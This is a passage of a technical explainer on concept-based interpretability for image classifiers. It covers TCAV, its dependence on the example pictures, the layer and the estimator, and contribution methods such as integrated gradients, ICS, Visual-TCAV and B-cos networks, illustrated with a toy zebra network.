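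They computed TCAV scores for two concepts. The examples for the object concept were pictures of the class, and the examples for the caption concept were captions surrounded by randomly shuffled pixels. For cabs, all four networks had relied more on the object than on the caption, whatever the noise level, and all four had high TCAV scores for the object. For cucumbers, accuracy on images without captions rose with the noise level, because misleading captions made the network rely on the cucumber itself, and the TCAV score for the object rose too.

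This is better evidence than the zebra ranking because the score followed a change in the network that the accuracy test had confirmed. But the test is small, with four networks and results for two classes, and Kim and colleagues judge the match from a chart without giving a correlation. Accuracy without captions is also only a rough guide to how much a network relies on them, because a network that can classify a picture from the object alone might still use a caption when there is one. The object concept for "cab" is also a set of cabs, so its direction should lie close to the class itself. Stripes are a harder case because they are only one property of a zebra.

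The study in which people read heatmaps correctly 52% of the time used networks from this experiment. Each worker saw heatmaps for one network, which had been trained with captions that were either always correct or always random. Each did six tasks of four pictures, covering three classes and two heatmap methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In more than half of the conditions, workers either saw no significant difference in importance between the object and the caption or chose the wrong one as more important. Whenever one heatmap method led workers to the right concept, the other did not.

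The workers never saw a TCAV score, so the study is evidence that people misread heatmaps, but it doesn't show that they would interpret TCAV scores correctly. A reader could also misread a TCAV score, for example by taking the 0.25 for stripes in the small network to mean that stripes hardly matter.

### From sensitivity to use

Kim and colleagues present TCAV as a way to find out which signals a network uses for its predictions. Schnoor and colleagues similarly treat the accuracy of the linear classifier as evidence that a network encodes a concept, and the sensitivity as evidence that the network uses it. For zebras, the argument runs as follows:

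1. The direction v stands for stripes.
2. The zebra score rises along v.
3. So the network uses stripes to recognise zebras.

The vector v can stand for stripes only if the classifier can separate striped pictures from other pictures it has not seen, so Kim and colleagues tested it on held-out examples. They also sorted images by their similarity to a concept direction and generated patterns that activate it strongly, so that people could check what it had captured. A direction can capture more than its name suggests. When they sorted striped pictures by a direction for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because of the suits in the CEO photographs.

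A small leak of this kind can greatly change a count of signs. If many example pictures of grass also contained horses, the grass direction might tilt slightly towards horse shape, say to (0, 0.1, 0.995). The sensitivity would then be 0.2 for all four zebras, and grass would score 1.0 even though the network ignores it. Schnoor and colleagues found a related problem in bird photographs, where the direction for an attribute such as a colour partly reflected which species had it. When they gave each species equal weight, the scores sometimes changed considerably. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) shows that a concept's score for one class can also differ between layers, even with the same pictures, for ImageNet classes such as "car wheel" and "lionfish".

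A stricter condition is that adding stripes to an image should move its activation along v. Pfau and colleagues tested this in two networks by making two versions of each image that differed only in the concept and measuring the difference between their activations. If one direction can represent the concept, these differences should point roughly the same way. The best single direction reproduced only 24% to 44% of the differences for clothing textures, depending on the layer, and 37% to 84% for contrast in medical images. The formula they print would give the error instead of the accuracy, but they interpret higher figures as better. A stripe direction may therefore describe the effect of stripes well in one network and poorly in another, and the linear classifier's accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which.

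TCAV directly measures whether the score rises along v, but only for very small steps, and a real difference in stripes is larger than that. Pfau and colleagues trained a network on tissue images after raising the contrast of the cancerous tissue, so that the network would learn to rely on contrast. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction moved. In one early layer, TCAV's sensitivity put pairs of images in the right order 45% of the time, which is no better than chance, while RCAV's fixed step did so 92% of the time. In three later layers, TCAV was right for 68% to 70% of the pairs and RCAV for 83% to 91%.

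The set-up may explain part of this gap. RCAV and the ground truth both use changes in the predicted probability, whereas TCAV, as Kim and colleagues define it, uses the class score. They also designed TCAV to describe whole classes, not to rank single images. Still, the result is a reason not to use one image's sensitivity to predict the effect of a visible change.

A longer step doesn't solve the problem of saturation either. Moving image A a full unit towards stripes leaves its score at 6. The effect appears only in the opposite direction, where reducing s from 2 to 0.5 lowers the score to 4. Long steps can also produce activations that no photograph would. In a layer that ends with ReLU, for example, no activation is negative, but a step along v can push some below zero. The rest of the network may respond to such values in a way that has little to do with how it handles zebras.

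If v does stand for stripes and the zebra score does rise along it, then adding stripes would raise the score, and in that sense the network uses them. But it may not have relied on stripes to recognise the zebras in the photographs. For example, if the small network's formula had another term, 3w, where w is the amount of water in the picture, the sensitivity to water would be 3 for every image and its TCAV score would be 1.0. Yet if none of the four photographs contained any water, water would have added nothing to their zebra scores.

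A concept can contribute to a class score even when the sensitivity to it is zero. The saturated images A, B and C, for example, get four of their six points from stripes. The gradient measures how the score would change if an image had slightly more stripes. Measuring how much the existing stripes contributed requires comparing the image with the same image without them.

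## How the examples, the layer and the estimator change a sensitivity score

A sensitivity score measures sensitivity to stripes only if the direction used to compute it represents stripes. That direction depends on the example pictures, the layer the activations come from and the formula used to separate those activations. In the small zebra network, the stripe direction (1, 0, 0) gives stripes a TCAV score of 0.25. If all the striped example pictures also show horses, and the other pictures show neither stripes nor horses, the direction becomes (1, 1, 0)/√2. The sensitivity along this direction is positive for all four images (1.41 for A, B and C, and 4.24 for D), so the score rises to 1.0 although the network has not changed.

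A small horse component in the stripes direction is enough to change the score, as with the tilted grass direction. If only one of 30 striped pictures shows a horse, subtracting the average activations gives a direction of about (1, 0.03, 0). The sensitivity of A, B and C is then only 0.07, but stripes still score 1.0. If the other pictures happen to contain more horses than the striped ones, these three sensitivities turn negative and the score falls back to 0.25.

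### What else the example pictures have in common

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, in *Explaining Explainability*, studied this problem with Elements, a set of artificial pictures. Each picture contains several small shapes whose colour, texture, size and position the experimenter controls. A class such as "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and triangles, so a network that recognises it accurately must use both concepts.

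They trained three networks on versions of the data that differed only in how often red and triangles went together:

- Every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely.
- Triangles were the only red shapes, but they also came in other colours.
- Everything red was a triangle, and every triangle was red.

Nicolson and colleagues call concepts entangled when the direction for one also picks out the other. The cosine between the directions for "red" and "triangle" rose as the two became more strongly associated in the data. It was not positive in the first version of the data, slightly positive in the second, and almost as high in the third as the cosine between repeated estimates of the same concept's direction.

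Entanglement changed the TCAV scores too. For the class "striped triangles", only stripes and triangles scored high across several layers when all combinations were equally likely. When triangles were the only red shapes, red scored high as well. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained a striped triangle. That is good evidence that the network can recognise a striped triangle without red. But red might still raise the class score, which would be reasonable after training on data in which everything red is a triangle. Recolouring the triangles and recording the class score would show whether it does.

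Concepts that exclude each other also affect each other's directions. A shape in Elements has only one colour, and the directions for different colours often had negative cosines. A step towards red is therefore also a step away from blue and green, so the TCAV score for red combines these effects.

The position of a concept in the example pictures can also affect the score. A convolutional network keeps its activations in a grid that roughly matches the picture, so a concept direction has a block of numbers for each place in the grid. The length of each block shows how much that place contributes to the sensitivity. When all the example pictures had their stripes on one side, the blocks on that side were the longest. For the class "striped triangles on the left", directions from examples with stripes on the left scored high, while directions from examples with stripes on the right often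 did no better than random ones. An analyst whose examples all had stripes on the right could have concluded that stripes don't matter to this class.

The images without the concept can also distort a direction. Nicolson and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to recognise melanoma, and tested concepts such as irregular blood vessels. The linear classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate when the contrast images were random. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% with images that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept.

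Nicolson and colleagues concluded that nobody could interpret the resulting TCAV scores, even though they matched medical knowledge. Irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, and many scores agreed across layers. But the direction for regular vessels was closest to the one for irregular vessels, with a cosine of 0.11, and its cosines with all other concepts were zero or negative. The two vessel directions were likely close because they were computed with the same contrast images, so both partly mean "unlike those images".

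A different picture collection can also change the direction. Wenkmann and Garreau cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which the directions that two collections gave for the same concept had a low cosine similarity.

### The same concept in different layers

Even with perfect example pictures, the score can depend on the layer. Suppose the small network has one more layer, which replaces s with m = min(s, 1) and leaves h and g unchanged. The zebra score is then 4m + 2h. In this later layer, the sensitivity to stripes is 4 for all four images and the TCAV score is 1.0, compared with 0.25 in the previous layer.

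Both scores are correct. Raising m in image A would change its zebra score and raising s would not, but m is already 1, the highest value any picture can produce.

Nicolson and colleagues call two directions consistent if adding one in the earlier layer has the same effect as adding the other in the later layer, for every input. In symbols, this means that

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

where a is the activation in the earlier layer and f computes the later layer from it. They prove that f must then consist of a linear map, a constant and possibly a term that repeats with exactly the period v₁, which a trained network is unlikely to contain. The step from s to min(s, 1) breaks this condition. Adding one unit of stripes raises m by 0.5 for image D and by nothing for image A, and no single v₂ can do both.

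Scores in real networks also contradicted each other across layers. In Elements, linear classifiers recognised the shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. But judging by the TCAV scores, crosses appeared to have a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in another. In ResNet-50, stripes appeared to matter to tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones, although the classifiers for stripes were more than 96% accurate in all of them.

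Such contradictions occurred in a minority of cases. For each combination of concept and class, Nicolson and colleagues counted the layers that scored above the average for random directions. The layers split evenly for 5.5% of combinations in Elements and 2.1% in ImageNet. At least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority for 23% of combinations in Elements and 14% in ImageNet.

Scores from layers near the output tend to be similar. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) compared scores in the penultimate layer with those in earlier layers, using four network architectures and five datasets. Agreement, defined as 1 minus the average absolute difference between the scores, was mostly above 0.75 for the four preceding layers. They therefore recommend the penultimate layer as a fast substitute for earlier ones, since a single dot product there replaces the gradients for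 all the images. But an agreement of 0.75 means that the scores differ by 0.25 on average, as much as a neutral score of 0.5 differs from a fairly high one of 0.75.

He, Sinha and colleagues (*GCAV*, 2025) try to remove the disagreement between layers by building one direction for the whole network. They compress the stripe direction from each layer to a common size, train a second network to align the compressed versions, and merge them. They then convert the merged direction back into one for each layer and compute the TCAV scores as usual. For dots and zebras in GoogLeNet, this reduced the standard deviation of the scores across layers from 0.218 to 0.019.

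The reduction is less impressive than it looks, because the training procedure directly penalises differences in TCAV scores between layers. In the small network, the scores of 0.25 and 1.0 were both correct, so forcing them to agree would make at least one of them wrong. The merged directions also didn't consistently separate stripes from other textures. These are the average scores for zebras across layers, before and after merging:

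| Network | Stripes | Zigzags | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.78 → 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.50 | 0.46 → 0.37 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.47 → 0.48 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.48 → 0.41 |

Merging widened the gap between stripes and zigzags in GoogLeNet, but the two tied in ResNet50V2. In MobileNetV2, zigzags scored higher than stripes before and after merging.

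### Classifiers and differences of means

A linear classifier predicts from an activation whether the picture is striped. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) recommend predicting the activation from the label instead. Their pattern direction is cov(a, t)/var(t), where a is the activation and t is the label. With two labels, this reduces to the mean activation for striped pictures minus the mean for the others.

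A classifier can give weight to features unrelated to the concept. Suppose striped and other pictures differ on average only in s, but s and h vary equally and have a correlation of −0.5 within each set. Adding half of h to s cancels some of the variation in s, which makes the two sets easier to separate. The best linear classifier therefore points along (1, 0.5, 0), and stripes score 1.0. The difference of means is still (1, 0, 0), which gives the original score of 0.25.

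The scale of the activations also affects a classifier. In an example with two numbers per activation, Pahde and colleagues multiplied the number that carried the concept by 1,000. Because that number was now so large, the classifier gave it only a tiny weight, and its direction turned away from the concept's. Rescaling the activations before training reduces this problem, but Pahde and colleagues note that analysts often skip this step.

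They also tested both methods against a known change in the pictures, by adding timestamps to skin photographs, brightening X-rays of children's hands and generating artificial birds with interchangeable parts. They measured how the activation changed between pictures with and without the feature. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the difference of means was closer to this change than the direction from a support vector machine, a common linear classifier. Yet the support vector machine separated the pictures better, so choosing the more accurate classifier can mean choosing the worse direction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) recommends checking directly how well a direction matches its concept.

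The weakness of a difference of means is that it includes every average difference between the two sets of pictures. If half of the striped pictures show horses, the direction will partly represent horses. A classifier can give horses less weight because stripes separate the two sets more reliably.

The choice of method doesn't always matter much. In *Probing the Probes*, different methods gave strongly correlated TCAV scores for the concept "dog" across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a small constant shift seemed to explain most of the differences. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) may partly explain why. It shows that ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means if the penalty is strong and the two sets of examples are equally large.

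Aslam and colleagues found that TCAV scores also varied less between runs when the direction was computed with the difference of means than with a support vector machine. This makes the scores easier to reproduce, but a direction that includes horses can also be reproducible.

### Why more pictures may not stabilise the score

Each random draw of contrast pictures gives a slightly different direction. Wenkmann and Garreau measure this variability by adding up the variances of all the numbers in the direction. They prove, under mild assumptions, that this sum falls as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. Their experiments with images, tables, text and combined image-and-text models confirmed this for N between 10 and 300. The variance of each image's sensitivity falls at the same rate.

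The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stopped falling because the sign function counts an image as 1 if its sensitivity is just above zero and as 0 if it is just below.

Schnoor and colleagues describe this with a simple model in *α-TCAV*. They treat the estimated sensitivity S of one image as a normally distributed quantity with mean μ and variance σ²/N. The probability that S is positive is then

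P(S > 0) = Φ(√N · μ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If μ is positive, this probability approaches 1 as N grows, so the sign becomes stable. If μ is zero, the probability is 0.5 for every N. The estimates get closer to zero, but half of them are still positive, and the variance of the count stays at 0.25, the highest possible value.

In the small network, images A, B and C have exactly zero sensitivity to stripes. If the random pictures tilt the stripe direction slightly towards horse shape, all three count as positive and stripes score 1.0, while a slight tilt the other way gives a score of 0.25. A larger N makes the tilt smaller, but the score still jumps between these two values. Adding more zebra photographs like these wouldn't stop the jumps, because their sensitivities are all measured along the same direction and change sign together.

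Sensitivities of exactly zero are probably rare in real networks, but values near zero cause a similar problem. If μ is 1% of σ, the sign is correct in 54% of draws with 100 pictures and in 84% with 10,000. Some of the plateaus that Wenkmann and Garreau observed up to N = 300 may therefore be very slow declines.

For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores. The variance of this average falls as 1/s, where s is the number of independent runs. In the small network, the average approaches 0.625, halfway between 0.25 and 1.0, if tilts in both directions are equally likely. For a stable direction, they recommend using as many pictures as possible in a single difference of means.

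### α-TCAV and the case against splitting the examples

Schnoor and colleagues advise against dividing the pictures among the directions, even when the aim is a stable score. Each direction is then estimated from fewer pictures, and the extra noise pulls the average score towards 0.5.

In their model, suppose that μ is a tenth of σ and the analyst has 400 pictures. A single direction based on all of them has the correct sign with probability 0.98. If the analyst instead splits the pictures into five sets of 80, each set's direction has the correct sign with probability 0.81, so the average score for this image falls to 0.81 and its variance rises from 0.022 to 0.030. Splitting helps if μ is zero, because it reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0.05.

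Their alternative, α-TCAV, computes one direction from all the pictures and replaces the count with the average of a smooth curve, Φ(αS), over the images of the class. The parameter α controls how steep the curve is. As α approaches zero, every image's score approaches 0.5, while a very large α gives the ordinary TCAV count. With α = 1, a single direction again gives stripes in the small network a score of about 0.625, the value that averaging many runs would approach.

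Schnoor and colleagues recommend choosing α according to the purpose of the score:

- α* = (1/σ)·√(N/(s − 1)) gives the same expected score as splitting the pictures among s directions, with no more variance.
- α† = √N/σ turns Φ(αS) into the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming that positive and negative values were equally plausible beforehand.

With 400 pictures, five directions and σ = 1, α* is 10 and α† is 20. The noise σ differs between images, so it is estimated for each one from its gradient and the estimated covariance of the direction.

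Neither choice corrects a direction that represents the wrong concept. In the example with one horse among 30 striped pictures, α = 1 gives a score of about 0.64, close to the clean direction's 0.625. But α† grows with the number of pictures. If a larger collection had the same share of horses and α† reached 100, stripes would again score 1.0. The sensitivity along this direction would indeed be positive, but because of the horses.

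The results were similar for the bird photographs, where directions partly reflected species. Of the four methods that Schnoor and colleagues compared, α-TCAV with α* had the lowest variance and the ordinary count had the highest. But for some of the smoothed methods, the error measured against the species-balanced direction grew slightly with more pictures, because there was less noise to hide the difference between the two directions. Smoothing also hardly changed the ranking of concepts, so an analyst who needs only a ranking may gain little from it.

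Another way to handle weak sensitivities is to set a threshold. *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026), which applies concept directions to models that predict where species live, describes Robust TCAV, which uses a threshold of 0.05. But the size of a sensitivity depends on the scale of the activations and the class score, so 0.05 may be negligible in one layer and large in another.

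### Altered example pictures

Someone can also deliberately make an irrelevant concept look important by altering the example pictures, without changing the network. He and colleagues applied such an attack, developed by Brown and Kvinge, to dots and zebras in GoogLeNet. In the targeted layer, the TCAV score for dots rose from 0.52 to 0.96. Using the merged GCAV direction weakened the attack but didn't stop it. The score then rose from 0.38 to 0.49 in that layer, and the average over all layers rose from 0.37 to 0.53.

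Schnoor and colleagues (2025) point out that the choice of pictures without the concept is fairly arbitrary and can strongly affect the direction. In a worst-case demonstration, they manipulated the direction itself and shifted the sensitivities of several classes up or down as they chose. A TCAV score is therefore weak evidence if the person who supplied the pictures has an interest in the result, unless someone else can repeat the test with different pictures.

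### Checks an analyst can run

Several checks can expose a bad direction without retraining the network:

1. Compute the cosines between related concepts. Opposites should not be each other's closest neighbours, as regular and irregular blood vessels were.
2. Make pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept, and compare the change in activation with the direction. This is the most direct test, but it requires pictures that someone can edit or generate.
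3. Repeat the analysis with other contrast pictures and with both ways of computing the direction. Mirroring the example pictures at random can also remove a bias in position. It made the classifiers for dark borders in skin photographs more accurate.
4. Report the scores for several layers next to those for random directions. In the melanoma network, rulers in the photograph had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in another, although the accuracies of the classifiers differed by less than 1%. Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion about rulers.
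5. Plot the sensitivities instead of only counting their signs. With one horse among 30 striped pictures, the cosine between the directions for stripes and horse shape is just 0.03, so the first check would miss the problem. A plot would show three images at 0.07 and one at about 4, which the TCAV score of 1.0 hides.

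## Contribution of a concept to the class score

The contribution of stripes is the part of a photograph's zebra score attributed to the stripes already in the picture, relative to a stated baseline. A concept's contribution can therefore be large even when the sensitivity is zero, as with the saturated stripes in image A. It can also be zero when the sensitivity is high, as with a concept that the photograph doesn't contain.

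### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues calculate contributions with a method called integrated gradients. It starts at the baseline x′, moves in a straight line to the input x, and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the distance that the feature has moved:

contribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

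Here F is the score, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For image A and a baseline of zero, s rises from 0 to 2. The slope of F with respect to s is 4 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 2. Multiplying this average by the change in s, which is 2, gives a contribution of 4 points.

| Image | Stripes | Horse shape | Grass | Zebra score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
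| A | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **Mean** | **3.5** | **2** | **0** | **5.5** |

Stripes contribute 3.5 of 5.5 points on average, or 64%, although their TCAV score is only 0.25. The two measures differ because the class score saturates. TCAV uses the gradient only at the end of the path, where the class score is flat for three of the four images, while integrated gradients also include the steep part of the path before that.

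The contributions in each row add up to the score. This property, called completeness, holds for any baseline if the total is taken as the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a contribution, and *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) similarly interprets each contribution as a portion of the change in the score. A TCAV score cannot be interpreted as a portion of that change.

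Completeness alone doesn't determine how to divide the score among features. Suppose the score is s·h, where s is stripes and h is horse shape, so stripes count only on a horse-shaped animal. If both features rise from 0 to 1, the straight path gives each feature half of the score. A path that adds all the stripes first gives the whole score to horse shape and none to stripes. Several proofs use sets of axioms to single out the straight path, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

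### Integrated gradients along a concept direction

Applied to an image, integrated gradients credit pixels, which leaves the viewer to guess the concept. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, applied the method to a layer's activations and a concept direction instead. With f(x) for the activation of image x, a′ for the baseline activation, v for a concept direction of length 1 and h for the rest of the network, their Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS) is

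ICS(x) = [(f(x) − a′) · v] × [average of ∇h(a) · v along the path from a′ to f(x)]

The first factor is how far the image lies from the baseline in the direction of stripes, and the second is the average sensitivity to stripes along the path between them. Schrouff and colleagues take h to be the predicted probability, so they measure contributions in percentage points rather than points of score. For a whole class, they average the ICS values of its images, so the result reflects both the size and the sign of each value.

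In the small network, the concept directions are the axes, so ICS gives the same figures as the table. If one of the 30 striped example pictures also shows a horse, the stripes direction tilts, but this raises the contribution of stripes in image A only from 4 to about 4.2. The same tilt moved the TCAV score from 0.25 to 1.0. A badly contaminated direction can still distort the result. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 receives all six points of image A, and adding the two points for horse shape would give eight, more than the class score of six. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that ICS does not generally satisfy completeness. It does so only if the concept directions are at right angles to one another and together span the whole layer.

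The sign of an ICS value is also easy to misread. Reversing v changes the sign of both factors and leaves their product unchanged, so "striped" and "the opposite of striped" have the same ICS. If dots lower a network's output and an image is less dotted than the baseline, "dotted" receives a positive contribution. A positive value therefore means that the image's position along the dotted axis raised the output, whether or not the image contains dots.

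For the last layer of a network with two classes, and a baseline chosen so that the network is undecided, Schrouff and colleagues derive a simple formula:

ICS = cos²(v, w) × (p − 0.5)

Here w is the layer's weight vector and p is the predicted probability. If p is 0.9 and the cosine is 0.5, the concept contributes 10 percentage points. If a noisy estimate of the direction lowers the cosine to 0.1, the contribution falls to 0.4 percentage points. Estimates are noisier when the layer has many activations and there are few example pictures, so a contribution near zero may mean only that the direction was poorly estimated.

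#### Tests with known answers

Schrouff and colleagues first tested ICS on pictures of red or green bars. They trained one network to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones, which it did perfectly on test images. Recolouring a bar changed the network's output by only 0.0011 on average, yet a linear classifier could identify the colour perfectly from every layer. Colour was significant under TCAV in two of the three layers. ICS was close to zero for colour, about +50 points for vertical bars and about −50 for horizontal ones.

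They also trained a second network to recognise colour, and measured how well each method distinguished a network that uses a concept from one that doesn't. Their contrast score is the concept's score in the network that uses it minus its highest score in the one that doesn't. For TCAV the ideal contrast is 0.5, because a used concept should score 1 and an unused one 0.5. The median contrasts for the two concepts in three layers were 0, 0, 1, 0.93, 0 and 1, because the TCAV scores of unused concepts jumped between 0 and 1 from one estimated direction to the next. The contrast for ICS, with a black image as the baseline, was between 0.33 and 0.56 and varied much less.

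ICS passed both parts of this test. The colour part is harder because the orientation network encodes colour without using it. The colour network hardly encodes orientation at all, so there a method only has to avoid assigning importance to a nearly random direction.

A more realistic dataset had objects such as dogs and backpacks pasted onto scenes such as bedrooms. Again, one network learned to name the object and another the scene. In the last layer of a ResNet50, ICS gave contrasts of 0.73 to 0.92 for six concepts, while most TCAV medians were still close to 0 or 1. The evidence for ICS is strong in this layer but weak in an earlier block, where the 95% intervals included zero for five of the six concepts.

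#### Zebras again

Schrouff and colleagues then computed ICS for 100 zebra photographs in the last layer of EfficientNet-B3, a newer image classifier, with a white image as the baseline. They compared each concept's ICS values with a null distribution from directions trained on shuffled labels. The values for "zebra", "striped" and "horse" were high, while those for "dotted" and "zigzagged" overlapped with the null distribution.

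TCAV gave a different result for dots and zigzags. Their scores, 0.18 and 0.0002, would normally mean that both concepts count strongly against zebra. Both results can be correct. A small step towards zigzags may lower the zebra score in nearly every photograph, but if the photographs contain no more zigzags than a white image does, zigzags have contributed nothing to the score.

The distributions can also be used to compare a single picture with the class. In three photographs taken from different distances, stripes contributed more and "horse" less as the animal filled more of the frame. Schrouff and colleagues say they picked these three by hand, so the photographs illustrate the method rather than test it.

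For the class basketball, TCAV gave a score of 1 to the ball, the jersey, the floor and the hoop, and scores of 0.91 and 0.85 to the players' perceived race and gender. ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second, and its values for race and gender were indistinguishable from the null. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that the network is unbiased. The classifier for race was only 75% accurate, and a poorly estimated direction tends to lower ICS.

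### What depends on the baseline

A contribution always answers the question "compared with what?". These are the contributions to the score of image A for three baselines:

| Baseline (s, h, g) | Baseline score | Stripes | Horse shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Plain horse on grass (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Average of the four zebras (1.625, 1, 0.75) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the four zebras, stripes account for 64% of the change from the first baseline and 100% of the change from the second. Compared with the average zebra, image A gains nothing from its stripes, while image D, whose stripes are faint, loses two points. All these figures are correct, but a share such as 64% is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline.

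Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline for which the prediction is near zero, and suggest a black image for image classifiers. But an image that looks empty to people may not be neutral to a network. Schrouff and colleagues found that their orientation network gave a black image a 62% probability of showing a vertical bar, and a white image 100%. With white as the baseline, the probability barely changes between the baseline and an image that does show a vertical bar, so there is almost no change to explain. Images of random pixels were no better, because the network confidently classified many of them as one orientation or the other.

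The choice of baseline can greatly change the size of the results. For the pasted objects and scenes, the contrasts were 0.73 to 0.92 with a baseline that moves the activation a fixed distance λ against the concept direction, 0.15 to 0.21 with a black image, and 0.03 to 0.06 with an undecided baseline. All three baselines separated used from unused concepts, but the sizes of their contrasts were not directly comparable.

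If the activation moves against the concept direction, the whole path runs along v, so the integral for ICS simplifies to h(a) − h(a − λv), the drop in the output after subtracting λ units of the concept. But the analyst has to choose λ. In the small network, λ = 1 gives stripes in image A no contribution, because s only falls from 2 to 1, while λ = 2 gives the expected 4 points. For image D, λ = 2 makes s negative and gives stripes 8 points, twice the image's score. Schrouff and colleagues warn that a small λ makes every concept look unimportant and a large one makes every direction look relevant.

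### Visual-TCAV

De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, also calculate a concept's contribution to the score of a single image, and add a map of where the network recognises the concept. Their method works on convolutional layers, which output a stack of grids called feature maps, each recording where one pattern occurs. For stripes and zebras, it has five steps:

1. Compute the stripe direction as a difference of means, and average it over all positions. This leaves one weight per feature map.
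2. Add up the image's feature maps with these weights and set negative values to zero. Rescale the result with limits taken from the striped and random examples, so that 0 means no stripes and 1 means clearly striped. This is the concept map.
3. Compute integrated gradients for the zebra score, with feature maps of zero as the baseline, and discard negative values.
4. Rescale the rest so that they sum to 1 for the class whose score has risen most from the baseline, and to proportionally less for the others.
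5. Multiply these values by the stripe weights, which run from 0 to 1 after discarding negative ones, and by the concept map. The sum is the attribution of stripes.

For a whole class, De Santis and colleagues average the attribution over 200 images. If a concept appears in only some images of a class, they use only those images. For pews, for example, they use church interiors, so the average shows how much pews contribute when they are present rather than across the whole class.

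#### Why the attributions don't add up

De Santis and colleagues warn against adding the attributions of several concepts together. A car has wheels, so the feature maps that respond to "wheel" also carry evidence for "car" and count toward both attributions. In image A of the small network, stripes would have an attribution of 4/6, or 0.67, if the concept map were 1. A second concept, "striped animal", with the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, would have weights of 1 for both stripes and horse shape and an attribution of 1.0. The two add up to 1.67 because the four points from stripes count twice. For the same reason, an analyst can't tell from the attributions whether they have tested every concept that matters.

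Discarding negative values also makes a single attribution harder to interpret. De Santis and colleagues examined an image of an ox that a network had labelled a dalmatian, and concluded that "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. That figure is strictly a share of the positive evidence. If other features had lowered the score, the contribution of "spotted" would have been a larger share of the final score.

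#### The tag experiment

To test the method, De Santis and colleagues reused the design of Kim and colleagues' caption experiment with cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They trained five small networks, each on a set of pictures in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% had a tag, a coloured square with the class's initial. They then gave every test picture the wrong tag. A network that still classified a picture correctly must have relied more on the object than on the tag.

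As the share of tagged training pictures rose, accuracy fell, most quickly for cucumbers. The attributions of the cucumber and of the misleading "T" tag followed this decline closely. TCAV gave sensible scores for the network trained without tags. For the other networks it scored both objects and tags highly, even where accuracy had fallen, because it counts only the sign of a concept's effect and ignores its size. As in the original experiment, the evidence that the attributions follow accuracy is a comparison of charts for a few small networks.

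Visual-TCAV credits only concepts that are present in an image, so it can't show when a network relies on a concept's absence. For example, the network trained only on tagged pictures ignored the "Z" and labelled anything without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" an attribution near zero, but it couldn't attribute the zebra score to the two missing tags.

De Santis and colleagues also removed each concept's direction from the last layer step by step, for 49 concept-class pairs. In all four networks, removing the concept with the highest attribution lowered the class score most on average. The test uses the same direction as the attribution, so it supports the attribution calculation but not the claim that the direction represents stripes.

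In another test, they replaced the zero baseline with average feature maps or random noise. The attributions changed by only 0.009 to 0.027 on average, depending on the network and the baseline. This stability is partly due to the fourth step, which makes the values for the leading class sum to 1 whatever the baseline and so hides any change in the total.

### FaCT and contributions that sum exactly

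Concept directions chosen by an analyst overlap and leave gaps, so their contributions rarely add up to the class score. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by changing the network, combining B-cos layers with a component that forces the network to compute its scores from a list of learned concepts.

#### B-cos layers

An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a function such as ReLU. These operations make it difficult to divide the class score exactly among concepts, as the small network shows. Near image A, the network's formula reduces to 0·s + 2h + 4. This sum is exact, but the four points from stripes appear in it as a constant that belongs to no concept.

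A B-cos unit has no bias. Its weight vector w has length 1, and its output for an input x is

(w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

where B is a setting above 1. The output is large only if the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. According to *B-cos Networks* (2022), this puts pressure on the weights during training to align with patterns that matter for the task.

For a given input, the cosine is a fixed number, so the unit's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. With B = 2, weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and inputs of 4 and 3, the dot product is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96. The output is their product, 4.61, and each input contributes half of it, 2.30. A stack of such layers also computes a weighted sum, because multiplying the layers' weights together gives one set of weights from the first layer's input to the class score. These weights change from image to image, but for each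 image the weighted inputs add up exactly to the class score.

#### The sparse autoencoder

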